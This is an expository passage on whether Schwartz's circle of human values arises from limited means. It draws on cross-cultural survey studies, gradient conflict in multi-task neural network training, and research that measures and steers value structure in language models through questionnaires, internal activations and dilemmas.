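*Structural equivalence of the values domain across cultures* (Fontaine, Poortinga and colleagues, 2008), which Schwartz coauthored, compared one student sample and one teacher sample from each of 38 countries. The theory described the average structure very well. Chance differences between samples explained some of the departures from it, but not all. The remaining departures followed a pattern, with a greater contrast between growth values (openness to change and self-transcendence) and protection values (conservation and self-enhancement) in more developed countries.

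*The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) reports that higher development very strongly predicted fewer misplaced items on the maps (a standardised coefficient of −0.879). The correlation between growth and protection values ranged from −0.7 in some samples to −0.2 in others, and it was more strongly negative in more developed countries (−0.765). Because the ratings were centred, −0.2 may mean there was hardly any opposition. *The structural organization of human values* (Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz, 2011) reports the same trend in European survey data.

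Strack and Dobewall thought both earlier papers had played down a strong effect, so they measured it without relying on centred correlations. For each of 98 European Social Survey samples, collected in 33 countries between 2002 and 2008, they estimated how much of the variance in 21 value items came from each of three sources.

| Source of variance | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
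| Habit of giving most items similar ratings | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) |
| Personal against social focus | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) |
| Growth against protection | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) |

In nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine, the conflict between growth and protection accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variance, about what a single item contributes. That share correlated 0.76 with an index of development that combined income per head with measures such as secure employment and broadband access. Strack and Dobewall conclude that, of the two conflicts, only the one between personal and social focus is universal. In the less developed countries, the circle becomes an ellipse or even a line.

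The two dimensions that disagree here run diagonally between Schwartz's two main oppositions, so losing the opposition between growth and protection merges the main oppositions rather than removing either one. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, by Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, covers 376 samples from 104 countries. In every sample, openness to change correlated negatively with conservation, and self-enhancement correlated negatively with self-transcendence. But openness to change also correlated negatively with self-transcendence, its neighbour on the circle, in all but one sample. Centring alone would produce correlations of around −0.33 among four groups of values, so the differences between countries are stronger evidence than the signs. In poorer countries, openness to change was further from self-transcendence and closer to self-enhancement. This overlap in people's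 values is the same one that turned the robot's circle into an ellipse.

### Does scarcity produce the conflicts?

The simple version of the scarcity idea fails. If scarcity produced value conflicts, poorer people should have more of them, and oppositions between values should be strongest in poor countries. But the opposition between growth and protection is weaker in poorer countries, and Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz found no reliable effect of national income on the two main oppositions once they took schooling into account.

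A more careful version of the argument is that people need options before their values can conflict over which one to take. Rudnev (2018) suggests in *Relations between values vary with economic development* that wealth gives people the resources to develop more complex value systems, which depend less on immediate profit. On this view, scarcity leaves people with one overriding choice, between looking after themselves and fitting in with others, and wealth adds a second choice. According to Strack and Dobewall, Fontaine and colleagues offered a related explanation, that people in less developed countries may face the conflict between growth and security less often, partly because of the kinds of work they do.

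Ratings are also an unreliable measure of conflict, because a conflict that everyone settles in the same way leaves no differences to correlate. In a village where a failed harvest means hunger, for example, every farmer might plant the safe crop and nobody would experiment. Exploring and protecting conflict sharply there, but a survey would find no opposition between them. Strack and Dobewall's data are consistent with this possibility: growth against protection accounted for more variance in samples where people on average gave growth values higher priority (correlation 0.81). The opposition could thus be weak in the ratings because the conflict is weak, or because it is so severe that hardly anyone can safely choose growth.

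Poor survey data could also explain part of the pattern. In samples where more people rated everything similarly, growth against protection accounted for less of the variance (correlation −0.71). Fontaine and colleagues suggested that people in some countries may have less practice with questionnaires. But careless answers should weaken both dimensions, and the tendency to rate everything similarly was almost unrelated to the strength of personal against social focus. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz add that the same measurement error is unlikely to appear in three different questionnaires. Poor data probably exaggerates the pattern without creating it.

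A lack of schooling can't be the main reason for Fontaine and colleagues' result, because they studied only students and teachers. In the larger comparison, national income accounted for up to 40 per cent of the differences in how groups of values correlated, and average years of schooling for at most 13 per cent. With income held constant, countries with more schooling had value structures closer to a single line, the opposite of what the education explanation requires. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz warn that the effects of income and schooling are hard to separate because the two tend to rise together. History may matter as well. Four of the five countries where the opposition between growth and protection nearly vanished used to be communist, and Strack and Dobewall point to the weak civil society in many such countries.

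None of these comparisons varies the limits that copying would remove. In both Austria and Turkey, a day has 24 hours and a person can be in only one place at a time. People in both countries also have bodies, anxieties, reputations and groups they depend on. Yet the contrast between growth and protection accounts for 22 per cent of the variance in one country and 2 per cent in the other, so having all the human limits is evidently not enough to guarantee both dimensions of the circle.

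## Test agents whose goals are written down

The designers of artificial agents write down the goals, know each agent's resources, and can rerun an agent with one limit changed. They can give it a second body, for example, which is impossible with a person. If limited resources are enough to produce a value circle, one should appear in these agents, where upbringing, anxiety and questionnaires can't affect the result.

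Artificial agents have their own complication, though, because one neural network often learns several tasks with the same adjustable numbers, called weights, and learning one task can make it worse at another. Suppose a phone app uses a single network to identify birds and to translate French menus. These goals don't conflict in the world, but a change to the weights that improves the bird identification may make the translation worse. This conflict comes from how the network learns, whereas no way of learning would remove the conflict between two tenants who want different temperatures in the same office.

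### Conflict in one place, harmony in another

Multi-objective optimisation is the study of problems with several goals, or objectives. *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives* (Purshouse and Fleming, 2003) says that two objectives conflict if a change to a solution improves one and makes the other worse, and are in harmony if the change improves both. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships* (Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin) also uses Purshouse and Fleming's label "independent" for objectives with neither relation. Competition has no separate label, so moving an hour from one objective to another counts as conflict, just as direct harm does.

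Purshouse and Fleming point out that the same two objectives can be in harmony in some situations and in conflict in others. The tenants who want 18 and 24 degrees both gain from more heat when the office is at 12 degrees. Between 18 and 24, every change that suits one is worse for the other, and above 24 both want less heat. A heating controller's goals are therefore in harmony at the start of a cold morning but soon conflict. More generally, once an agent has made every change that helps both goals, only conflicts remain. A competent agent may therefore show more conflict between its goals than a beginner with the same goals.

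A single number can hide such differences. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues start with non-dominated solutions, those for which no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They compare these solutions in pairs. The Kendall correlation between two objectives is the number of pairs in which the same solution is better on both, minus the number in which each solution is better on one, divided by the total number of pairs. They treat values below −0.5 as strong conflict and values above 0.5 as strong harmony. In one of their examples, two objectives conflict over half the range and are in harmony over the other half, so the overall correlation makes them look independent.

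Another example from Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues has 19 solutions and three objectives. No solution scores above 50 on all three, so there is a clear three-way trade-off, but the correlations between pairs of objectives are only −0.30, −0.33 and −0.33. They conclude that pairwise correlations can miss a trade-off among three objectives.

Those correlations also have a simpler cause. Looking only at the best compromises produces negative correlations by itself, much as centring does with value ratings. With three objectives and no ties, if neither of two solutions dominates the other, one must be better on two objectives and the other on the third. One pair of objectives then agrees and two pairs disagree, so the three correlations average −1/3 whatever the objectives are. With two objectives, the correlation is always −1. With ten, the effect hardly matters, because excluding dominated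 solutions rules out only two of the 1,024 possible patterns of better and worse.

### Two tasks, one set of weights

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, a program calculates the gradient for each task, which is the direction of weight change that increases the task's error fastest. The task's update goes in the opposite direction. The simplest way to train a network on several tasks is to add their updates together.

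In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. In that case, a small step down one task's gradient reduces errors on that task but increases them on the other. This cosine is the same measure as the cosine between two effect vectors, with changes to weights in place of actions.

To reduce the harm, Yu and colleagues remove from each gradient the part that points against the other:

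new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

Here g₁·g₂ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |g₂| is the length of g₂. The same formula works for updates, which are gradients with the signs reversed. Suppose the app's network has only two weights, and the update is (1, 0) for birds and (−3, 4) for French. These have lengths 1 and 5, and their product is −3, so the cosine is −3/5, or −0.6.

The new update for birds is (1, 0) + (3/25)(−3, 4) = (0.64, 0.48), and for French it is (−3, 4) + 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). Each is at right angles to the other task's original update. For a small step, progress on a task is proportional to the dot product of its original update and the change made.

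| Change to the weights | Progress on birds | Progress on French |
|---|---|---|
| Birds update alone: (1, 0) | 1 | −3 |
| French update alone: (−3, 4) | −3 | 25 |
| Sum of the two: (−2, 4) | −2 | 22 |
| Sum after projection: (0.64, 4.48) | 0.64 | 16 |

With the plain sum, the larger French update outweighs the bird update, and the network gets worse at birds. After projection, it gets better at both. On each task, it makes 64 per cent (1 minus the square of the cosine) of the progress that the task's own update would have brought.

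If the cosine is −1, that share falls to zero and training stops. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen at a poor solution, although the random variation in ordinary training makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely. The tenants' thermostat has only one dial, so between 18 and 24 degrees the cosine is always −1. Projection is good at finding changes that help both goals, but it cannot divide a loss between them, so on a cold morning it would heat the office to about 18 degrees and stop. Simple averaging could go on to 21.

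Yu and colleagues expect conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one is also much larger than the other and the errors have high curvature. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected from the gradients and hurts the other task more. They don't think conflict alone is harmful, since averaging the gradients should still reduce the total error. They report that projection improved results by more than 30 percentage points in some problems where an agent learns several tasks by trial and reward.

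Later work is more critical of projection. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that projection has no clear objective at each step and works well only if the tasks are processed in random order. This suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) cite several comparisons in which averaging the tasks' errors often did as well as methods of this kind that need more computation.

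It is unclear how much gradient conflict affects the finished network. *Learning Task-preferred Inference Routes for Gradient De-conflict in Multi-output DNNs* (2023) reports that more conflict was associated with slower learning on a standard image dataset. But *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that conflict changed the path of training but did not explain how well the network performed on new data.

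Conflict also tends to grow during training, as *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) reports for language models. Some growth is expected whatever the tasks are, because the updates must cancel out when the total error reaches a minimum. If two tasks still have errors to reduce at that point, their updates have a cosine of −1. Ten updates of equal length have an average cosine of −1/9, or about −0.11, the same as for ten tasks that share a fixed budget. A network that can do every task perfectly is an exception, because it has no updates left to compare.

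### Several rewards for one language model

Large language models may be less prone to gradient conflict. *PiKE* (2025) reports that such conflict is common in image networks and small language models but rare in the training of large language models, where the gradients for different tasks usually point in similar directions or are nearly unrelated.

The definition of conflict may explain part of this. *PiKE* counts a conflict only if a task's gradient opposes the combined gradient of all the tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues compare tasks in pairs. Two equally long gradients 120 degrees apart have a cosine of −0.5, so they conflict by the pairwise definition. But following their sum still helps both tasks, so *PiKE* wouldn't count them as conflicting.

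Goals can conflict when developers train a model to satisfy several preferences at once, such as being helpful and being safe. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this an ongoing challenge. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) studies a model that works from lists of product titles and learns from likes, dislikes and clicks. The paper warns that adding a gradient for users' interests to one for accuracy and completeness can damage the model's core abilities, and it keeps the rewards separate when updating the model.

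In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weighted sum of objectives may miss changes that would improve them all. Their method learns directly from people's choices between pairs of answers and uses a modified form of conflict-averse gradient descent, a later method related to projection. They prove that it approaches a point where no small change would improve every objective. It reached better trade-offs than existing methods in tests on summarisation and safety with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

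If a new training method improves one objective without making the other worse, the earlier conflict between them was at least partly due to the training. Some conflict would remain under any method. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour, for example, no answer can both give him what he wants and be safe. Most requests are not like this. Helpfulness and safety can be compatible on cooking questions and conflict on questions about poison, so their average relation depends on what people ask.

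### Bigger networks and separate weights

If gradient conflict came from a shortage of weights, bigger networks should have less of it. Royer and colleagues varied the width and depth of networks trained on four collections of images. For each pair of tasks or image types, they compared a network trained on both with networks of the same size, each trained on only one. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) compared three sizes of Swin, a pre-trained image network.

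*Preventing Conflicting Gradients in Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2024) studied networks that predict when the next event in a series will happen and what kind it will be. It varied the networks' size and also compared them with versions that use separate weights for the two predictions.

| What changed | Gradient conflict | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Width and depth of image networks (Royer and colleagues) | Hardly changed | Joint training tended to do better, relative to separate training, in larger networks |
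| Size of a pre-trained image network (*Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning*) | Increased with size | Not necessarily worse in larger networks |
| From 25,000 to 100,000 weights (*Preventing Conflicting Gradients in Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes*) | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Separate weights for the two predictions (*Preventing Conflicting Gradients in Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes*) | None, by definition | Better, with a larger effect than adding weights |

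So adding weights to a network doesn't reduce conflict the way adding a second van does for a delivery firm. The conflict seems to come more from tasks sharing weights than from a shortage of weights. But the cosine measures only the direction of the updates, not their size. A large network may have learned both tasks so well that the remaining updates are tiny but still point in opposite directions. This could explain why joint training did better in the larger networks Royer and colleagues tested, although conflict hardly fell.

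A network's training method can also change how much the same tasks conflict. In *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2022), networks learned two recognition tasks from composite images, such as two handwritten digits in one picture. In ordinary training, the tasks conflicted in about half the small batches of examples. When the researchers steered training towards weights where small changes hardly affect the errors, the share fell to less than 5 per cent.

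A conflict rate of one half is what we would expect from unrelated gradients, since their cosines would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The fall to under 5 per cent is more informative, because it means the gradients nearly always pointed in compatible directions. The correct answer for one digit never rules out the correct answer for the other, so all of this conflict came from the learner.

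### Four needs and one body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built agents whose goals conflict because of their environment. Each agent moves around a grid with four resources, one concentrated in each corner. It has four internal levels, comparable to food or water, which start at 0.5 and have a target of 5. Each level falls by 0.004 per step and rises when the agent reaches the matching resource. The agent sees only the squares around it and can move in four directions. It has to learn while its levels are falling, in a single run of 30,000 steps.

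One version of the agent uses a single network, which is rewarded for reducing the agent's overall distance from the four targets, with large shortfalls counting disproportionately. The other version has a separate network for each need, rewarded only for that need's level. Each network estimates how good each move would be for its need, and the agent takes the move with the highest total. Each version has about 1.09 million weights in total, so the separate networks don't have an advantage in size.

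The version with four networks reached stable levels sooner. It also needed almost no random exploration, whereas the single network needed a carefully chosen amount. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need makes the agent explore on behalf of the others. Halfway through some runs, they fixed one level at 20, far outside the range the agent had encountered. The single network then maintained the other three levels poorly and didn't clearly recover, while the separate networks still maintained them well.

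The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to varied environments. The separate networks were better at handling changing conditions and a growing number of conflicting needs.

Separate networks improve learning, but the agent still has only one body, so a step towards one corner is a step away from the opposite one. A shortage of resources doesn't cause this conflict, because the resources in this world never run out. Dulberg and colleagues didn't vary the supply or the number of bodies. If the agent had a body in every corner, all feeding the same four levels, it would no longer have to choose between corners.

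The conflict is also much milder over a longer period. One trip round the corners takes 40 steps, during which each level falls by only 0.16. The agent can therefore meet all four needs by attending to them in turn, much as people do with competing values.

These four needs form a simple circle for the same reason the boat's landing stages do. From the centre, the directions to neighbouring corners are 90 degrees apart, so neighbouring needs have a cosine of 0 and opposite needs have a cosine of −1. But the circle depends on where the agent is. From one corner, the directions to the other three lie within 90 degrees of each other, so none of those three needs conflicts with another.

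### Do two dimensions account for the relations?

Four goals placed in the corners of a square are too easy a test of whether written-down goals form a circle. A better test would use many objectives that nobody had arranged in a plane, to see whether two trade-off dimensions still accounted for most of the conflict and compatibility among them.

The general theory gives little reason to expect this. Purshouse and Fleming explain that if M objectives all conflict, the best compromises form a surface with M − 1 dimensions. Ten objectives would therefore give a nine-dimensional surface, provided the agent has enough independent ways to act. Describing that surface with ten points per dimension would take a billion points, compared with ten for two objectives.

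Engineers therefore try to reduce the number of objectives. *Improved Regularity Model-based EDA for Many-objective Optimization* (2018) lists several methods, many of which use principal component analysis to find the main dimensions in a table of correlations. *Drone Flocking Optimization using NSGA-II and Principal Component Analysis* (2022) describes the procedure. Each row of the data is a solution, each column is an objective, and the correlations between columns show which objectives are redundant. The same analysis would give the share of variance in the first two dimensions, one of the numbers needed to test for a circle.

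*Many-Objective Software Remodularization using NSGA-III* (2020) includes a table of relations between seven objectives in reorganising the code of large programs. Some pairs conflict, others support each other, and every objective conflicts with a different set of the others. This rules out two patterns seen in other agents: equal conflict between all goals, as with tasks that share a fixed budget, and two opposed groups, as with the office thermostat's goals. The seven objectives could form a circle, but many arrangements in three or more dimensions would also fit.

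It is hard to find a published test that also checks whether two dimensions are enough and whether the relations fall and rise again around a circle. But the experiment would need fairly few resources. Researchers could extend Dulberg and colleagues' grid to a simulated world with many independent kinds of action, such as moving, digging, trading and repairing. They would draw ten goals at random from a long list, because a designer who picked them by hand could create a circle without noticing.

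The researchers would then train a separate agent for each goal and record how it affects all ten goals, compared with an agent that acts at random. Dividing each effect by the best score for that goal gives a table of how much progress an agent makes on one goal while doing what is best for another. This is how the cosine between effect vectors was defined. Because no two agents share weights, any conflict in the table must come from the world. Pursuing one goal can affect a second goal differently than pursuing the second affects the first, so the researchers should publish the full table before averaging the two directions to draw a map.

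If the ten goals were unrelated, two dimensions would account for about 20 per cent of the variance, compared with 100 per cent for the boat and its landing stages. The researchers would repeat the test with new starting positions to see whether the order stays the same. They would also repeat it in many worlds with different goals to see how often a circle appears. If limited means are enough to produce a circle, it should appear in most of these worlds, not only in those where two trade-offs happen to dominate.

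Next, the experimenters would change one limit at a time by adding a second body, a larger battery or more of a scarce resource. They would also train a single network on all ten goals and compare its gradients with the table. If two goals conflict in the gradients but not in the table, the conflict comes from the learner. They should measure the gradients well before training settles, because once it settles the updates would cancel out whether or not the goals conflict.

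Even a clear circle in this table would not show whether an agent's priorities come to reflect which of its goals are compatible and which conflict, because the designers would have fixed those priorities. To test this, the researchers could let several hundred agents adjust the importance of each goal based on how easily they attain it, as Schwartz thinks people usually do. They could then correlate the resulting priorities across agents, as he correlated ratings across people.

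## Test the values of language models

The agents in the grid had no information about human values, so a circle among their goals couldn't have been a copy of ours. Language models, however, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about what people want and what they give up to get it. If a model shows the value circle, it may have learned the pattern from that writing, whether or not any of its own goals conflict.

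Researchers can look for the circle in a model's answers, its internal representations or its choices. Answers are the weakest evidence, because a model whose ratings on value questionnaires correlate as people's do may only be good at imitating people. Representations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. If the ten values form a circle there, the model has learned more than how to fill in a questionnaire, but it may only have learned what the words mean. Choices are the strongest evidence, because they can show whether acting on one value sets another back, as Schwartz's explanation requires. But the conflict has to come from the effects of the model's actions rather than from a question that allows only one answer.

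### Answers from invented people

A single completed questionnaire provides ratings but no correlations, whether a person or a model fills it in. For *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) therefore had six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, each answer the same 57 items 300 times for each of five kinds of prompt. The items cover the nineteen values of Schwartz's refined theory. The researchers drew a map from each set of answers and fitted it as closely as possible to a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They then added up the squared distances between matching points, so a total of 0 would be a perfect match. They did this at two levels of randomness in the models' answers.

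| Prompt | What it added to the questionnaire | Mismatch with the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Names | A title and a surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic | An age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Persona | A short description of a person, written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | Something the person cares about, such as obeying all rules and laws | 0.10 to 0.23 |

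With the basic prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers every time or gave inconsistent answers to items that measured the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that we can't treat a language model as an individual with a coherent set of priorities. The value anchor gave the best match, or tied for best, in all but one comparison.

Each anchor mentions only one value, so the anchors alone do not explain the circle. If a model raised its rating of that value and treated the other eighteen alike, every pair of values would have a correlation of −1/18, or about −0.06. The values would then all compete equally, as the program's ten tasks do, and would not form a circle. Instead, the models also gave high ratings to the anchor's neighbours and the lowest ratings to values on the far side of the circle. For all the models except Gemma 2 9B, the ratings roughly followed a sine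 curve.

A curve like this is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose an anchor at angle a changes the rating of a value at angle b by cos(b − a), and the anchors are evenly spaced and equally common. Then the correlation between two values across all the anchors is the cosine of the angle between them, as it was for the boat's landing stages. So the information about which values go together came from the models, not the prompts. But the prompts spread the invented people evenly around the circle, and real populations may not be spread that way.

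The prompts that mention no values are therefore a fairer test, and their results vary widely. Gemma 2 9B came within 0.12 of the human map when the prompt gave only a name, while Gemini Pro's mismatch on the same kind of prompt was as high as 0.71.

In a later study with broader prompts, *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) asked seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of ten values, such as power, and repeated this for each value. They then combined the answers into simulated populations. Up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value. The simulated populations matched human data best when the models' answers without a value prompt represented these people.

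They scored how well the model maps matched the human map, with 100 as a perfect match, and the results ranged from 71 to 88. If the human map were a perfect circle of ten evenly spaced values, ten points placed at random would score less than 20 on average, and two opposing clumps would score about 42. Four clumps, one for each of Schwartz's broad groups, would score about 82 even with no values between them. The scores are therefore good evidence for the two main oppositions, but they don't show whether the values form a full circle. Rozen and colleagues' gradual curve is better evidence for a full circle.

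Yehudai and colleagues also checked whether inducing a value affects how models respond to statements about religion, politics, ethics and personality. In Qwen3-235B, the answers given when openness to change was induced correlated negatively with those given when conservation was induced. The same was true of self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The models' answers about donations, helping and everyday behaviour were also related to values in much the same way as people's.

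The match with people was much weaker when a model was given only a completed value questionnaire and had to work out the person's values from it. The average score for these links between values and behaviour fell from 59 to 41.5. The models seem better at acting out a named value than at inferring a whole set of priorities.

### The same model, asked again

If a model had value priorities of its own, they should show up when nobody assigns it a role. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, tested this with a Q-sort, a method in which respondents sort statements into columns from most to least important, with a fixed number of places in each column. They used 140 moral statements and nine columns, with only eight places in the top column, so promoting one statement means moving another down.

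A Q-sort therefore forces values to compete, like tasks that share a fixed budget. This makes it a fair way to measure priorities, but the competition isn't evidence that the values conflict outside the exercise.

Thirty-five people and twelve models sorted the statements. The people's sorts formed three common viewpoints, which the researchers named "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". The study used these viewpoints as the human reference, so it didn't test for Schwartz's circle. The best match between a model's structure and the human one was only 0.37, on a score that works like a correlation. Another measure, which compares the distances between statements, never exceeded 0.18.

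These low scores are weaker evidence of a difference between models and people than they seem. The human structure comes from differences between 35 people, but each model's structure comes from differences between ten runs with the same instructions. Those differences may be little more than noise. Two Qwen models produced the same order every time, which left researchers no differences to correlate, even though the models' priorities may be perfectly stable.

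GPT-5.1's rankings were unstable, with a correlation of about 0.48 between repeated runs. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions, the correlation between each wording's average rankings was only 0.10 at one randomness setting and 0.30 at the other. They ran each wording just three times, so the figures are rough. But if changing a few words can reorder most of the list, the ranking depends at least as much on the wording as on any priorities in the model.

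Human-like correlations thus appear reliably when a model plays many people who care about different things. This is evidence that the model has learned how people's values go together, but not that it has a value circle of its own, because a model can portray values it doesn't hold.

### Finding a direction for each value

Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. They can find the direction by comparing the activations for texts that express the concept with the activations for texts that don't.

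Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, had a model answer 26,334 questions that real users had put to chatbots. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. The researchers averaged the activations, which are lists of numbers, for each group. They then subtracted the average for the other answers from the average for those that expressed the value, which gave a direction for that value. If each list had only two numbers, and answers that express security averaged (5, 2) while the rest averaged (3, 3), the direction for security would be (2, −1). In Qwen2.5-7B, the model they studied most closely, each list has 3,584 numbers.

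They found two directions for each value, one from answers the model gave without any instructions about values and one from answers it gave when instructed to prioritise the value. They then split each pair into a shared axis, which captures what the two directions have in common, and a difference axis at right angles to it.

When the ten shared axes were mapped, two dimensions accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variance, compared with about 22 per cent for ten unrelated directions. The values also formed groups that matched Schwartz's four broad ones. The difference axes didn't form a circle, which shows that the mapping method doesn't produce one from just any ten directions in the model.

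The evidence is better for the two oppositions than for the order of all ten values, as in many human samples. The fit to the theoretical circle was about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four groups, where 1 is perfect, and better than chance for the ten separate values. The components behind the directions also suggest that the directions partly reflect topics in the text. The table of leading shared neurons (single units in the network) lists the same three for conformity and power. One of them responds to language about safety, approval and caution, which is common in writing about both rules and authority.

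An earlier study, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a less orderly picture. The researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of texts about the same situation, in which a character acts on a value in one text and against it in the other. They then trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of text, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the value's direction. They used paired texts because simpler examples of "security" were often about digital or financial security, so the direction would have captured those topics instead of the value.

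In Llama-2-7b-chat, values from the same broad group had similar directions, as the theory predicts. But some values that should be opposites, such as security and self-direction, also had similar directions. This is surprising because the texts should have made these two directions less similar. Words such as "freely" were common in the examples of acting against security but not in the examples of acting on it.

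The two studies may disagree because they used different models and methods, but both results could also be true of the same model. Suppose all ten directions share a component, perhaps a positive tone, that makes up 60 per cent of each direction's squared length, and that the remaining parts of security and self-direction are exactly opposite. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so they are slightly similar. The usual mapping method first subtracts the average of all ten directions, which removes the shared component, as centring does with ratings, and leaves the two values opposite each other.

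Jin and colleagues' results for another model, Llama-3-8B, are slight evidence of such a component. They found the words that each direction makes most likely, and "inspiring" appeared for both stimulation and universalism.

### Steer one value and watch the others

The common component matters when researchers steer a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of one of these directions to its activations while it writes. If the model's tendency to express a value depends on how far its activations point in that value's direction, we can predict the side effects. Adding four units of the security direction changes self-direction by four times the cosine between them. Self-direction falls by four if the cosine is −1 but rises by 0.8 if the cosine is 0.2, even though the two values are opposites on a map that leaves out the common component.

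Steering changes what models write. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B towards each of the ten values in turn. On a six-point scale, its questionnaire score for the chosen value rose by an average of 1.86 points with the directions from uninstructed answers and 2.44 points with the other directions. Directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they capture more than particular English words.

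One of their checks comes close to the experiment we need. They steered the model on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures trade-offs between rewards and ethical behaviour by having models choose actions in text-based games. Steering towards power increased both power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. Steering towards one value therefore weakened behaviour associated with its opposite.

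This is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it covers only one pair of opposites. A fuller experiment would steer a model towards each of the ten values and score its behaviour on all ten, producing the same kind of ten-by-ten table as the experiment with written-down goals. If the values form a circle, the effects should shrink steadily with distance from the chosen value and become negative on the opposite side. The experiment should also steer the model with random vectors of the same length as a control, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model.

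Jin and colleagues' results show why this control is necessary. When they steered Llama-2-7b-chat on every question, its average score on four knowledge tests unrelated to values fell from 0.476 to 0.272. With a filter that switched steering on only for questions about values, the score was 0.455. Valuing tradition doesn't make someone forget astronomy, so this interference comes from how the network works. If steering towards achievement made a model less helpful, we would have to rule out the same kind of damage before calling the result a conflict between values.

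### Dilemmas that already contain the conflict

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* tests ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 1,440 situations where two values conflict. In one, a country wants to build a dam that would give it regional dominance but devastate the ecosystem downstream. GPT-4o wrote the questions from 36 outlines and scored how strongly each reply expressed a value.

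The dam sets power against universalism because the outline includes the damage downstream. If the dam in the outline had instead supplied neighbouring countries with cheap electricity, the same project would have served both values. The study uses only 12 of the 45 possible pairs of values, all from opposite sides of the circle, so it includes no pairs of neighbours. It can therefore measure which value a model favours in a conflict, but it can't test whether the circle correctly predicts which values conflict.

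Adding the missing pairs wouldn't be enough, because a writer can invent a dilemma for any two values. A daughter may have to choose between a family custom and obedience to her parents, although tradition and conformity are neighbours on the circle. A better test would give a model open-ended tasks, let it choose its own actions, and record how often an action that advances one value harms or helps another.

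The study does show changes in models' priorities between settings, which don't follow the circle well. The researchers compared each model's replies to the dilemmas with its answers to an abstract questionnaire. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 on a six-point scale, while tradition rose by 0.78. These two values share a wedge of the circle, so we would expect them to move together. Self-direction, which is opposite tradition, also rose, by 0.65. Benevolence rose by 0.64, while its neighbour universalism fell by 0.53.

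The opposing values can't explain the split between conformity and tradition, because both were tested against self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. But each value appeared in only nine outlines, so a few details could have made a large difference. If conformity means keeping quiet about a manager's mistake and tradition means holding a grandmother's harvest festival, most people would favour tradition too. The abstract questionnaire may also contribute to the split, because a model may favour following rules in general but choose against the particular rule in a dilemma.

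Compromises could explain why tradition and self-direction both rose. A model might suggest that the family hold the festival but let the daughter choose her own career. That reply expresses both values, so both could score highly even though the question presented them as conflicting.

In another part of the study, the prompts described an emergency and forbade any compromise. Tradition fell by 0.54 compared with the ordinary dilemmas, and self-direction fell in most models, as this explanation predicts. But conformity rose by 0.33, so it again diverged from tradition, this time in the other direction. Security rose by 0.58, while stimulation and hedonism fell, which fits the opposition between conservation and openness to change quite well. An urgent order in an emergency may lead a model to favour safety and obedience, whatever its usual priorities.

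The researchers could help separate these explanations by changing only the reason in each outline and keeping the people, the action and what they give up the same. In one version, the family holds the festival because its ancestors always did, and in the other because the neighbours expect it. If models still favour tradition over conformity, the difference comes from how they treat the two values. If the gap disappears, it came from the scenarios.

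In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, a one-sentence instruction could also replace a model's whole order of priorities. When GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max was told to act on a single value as its supreme principle, that value became the top priority every time, even if it had been last before. People's priorities, by contrast, are supposed to reflect years of experience with what they can and can't pursue together.

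In all ten models, the replies supported universalism and self-direction on average, even when the prompts invited criticism of these values. The replies were slightly negative about power and conformity even when the prompts invited praise. Models may therefore have some lasting preferences among values, possibly from their training, even though they readily act out other values.

### Values in the models' own words

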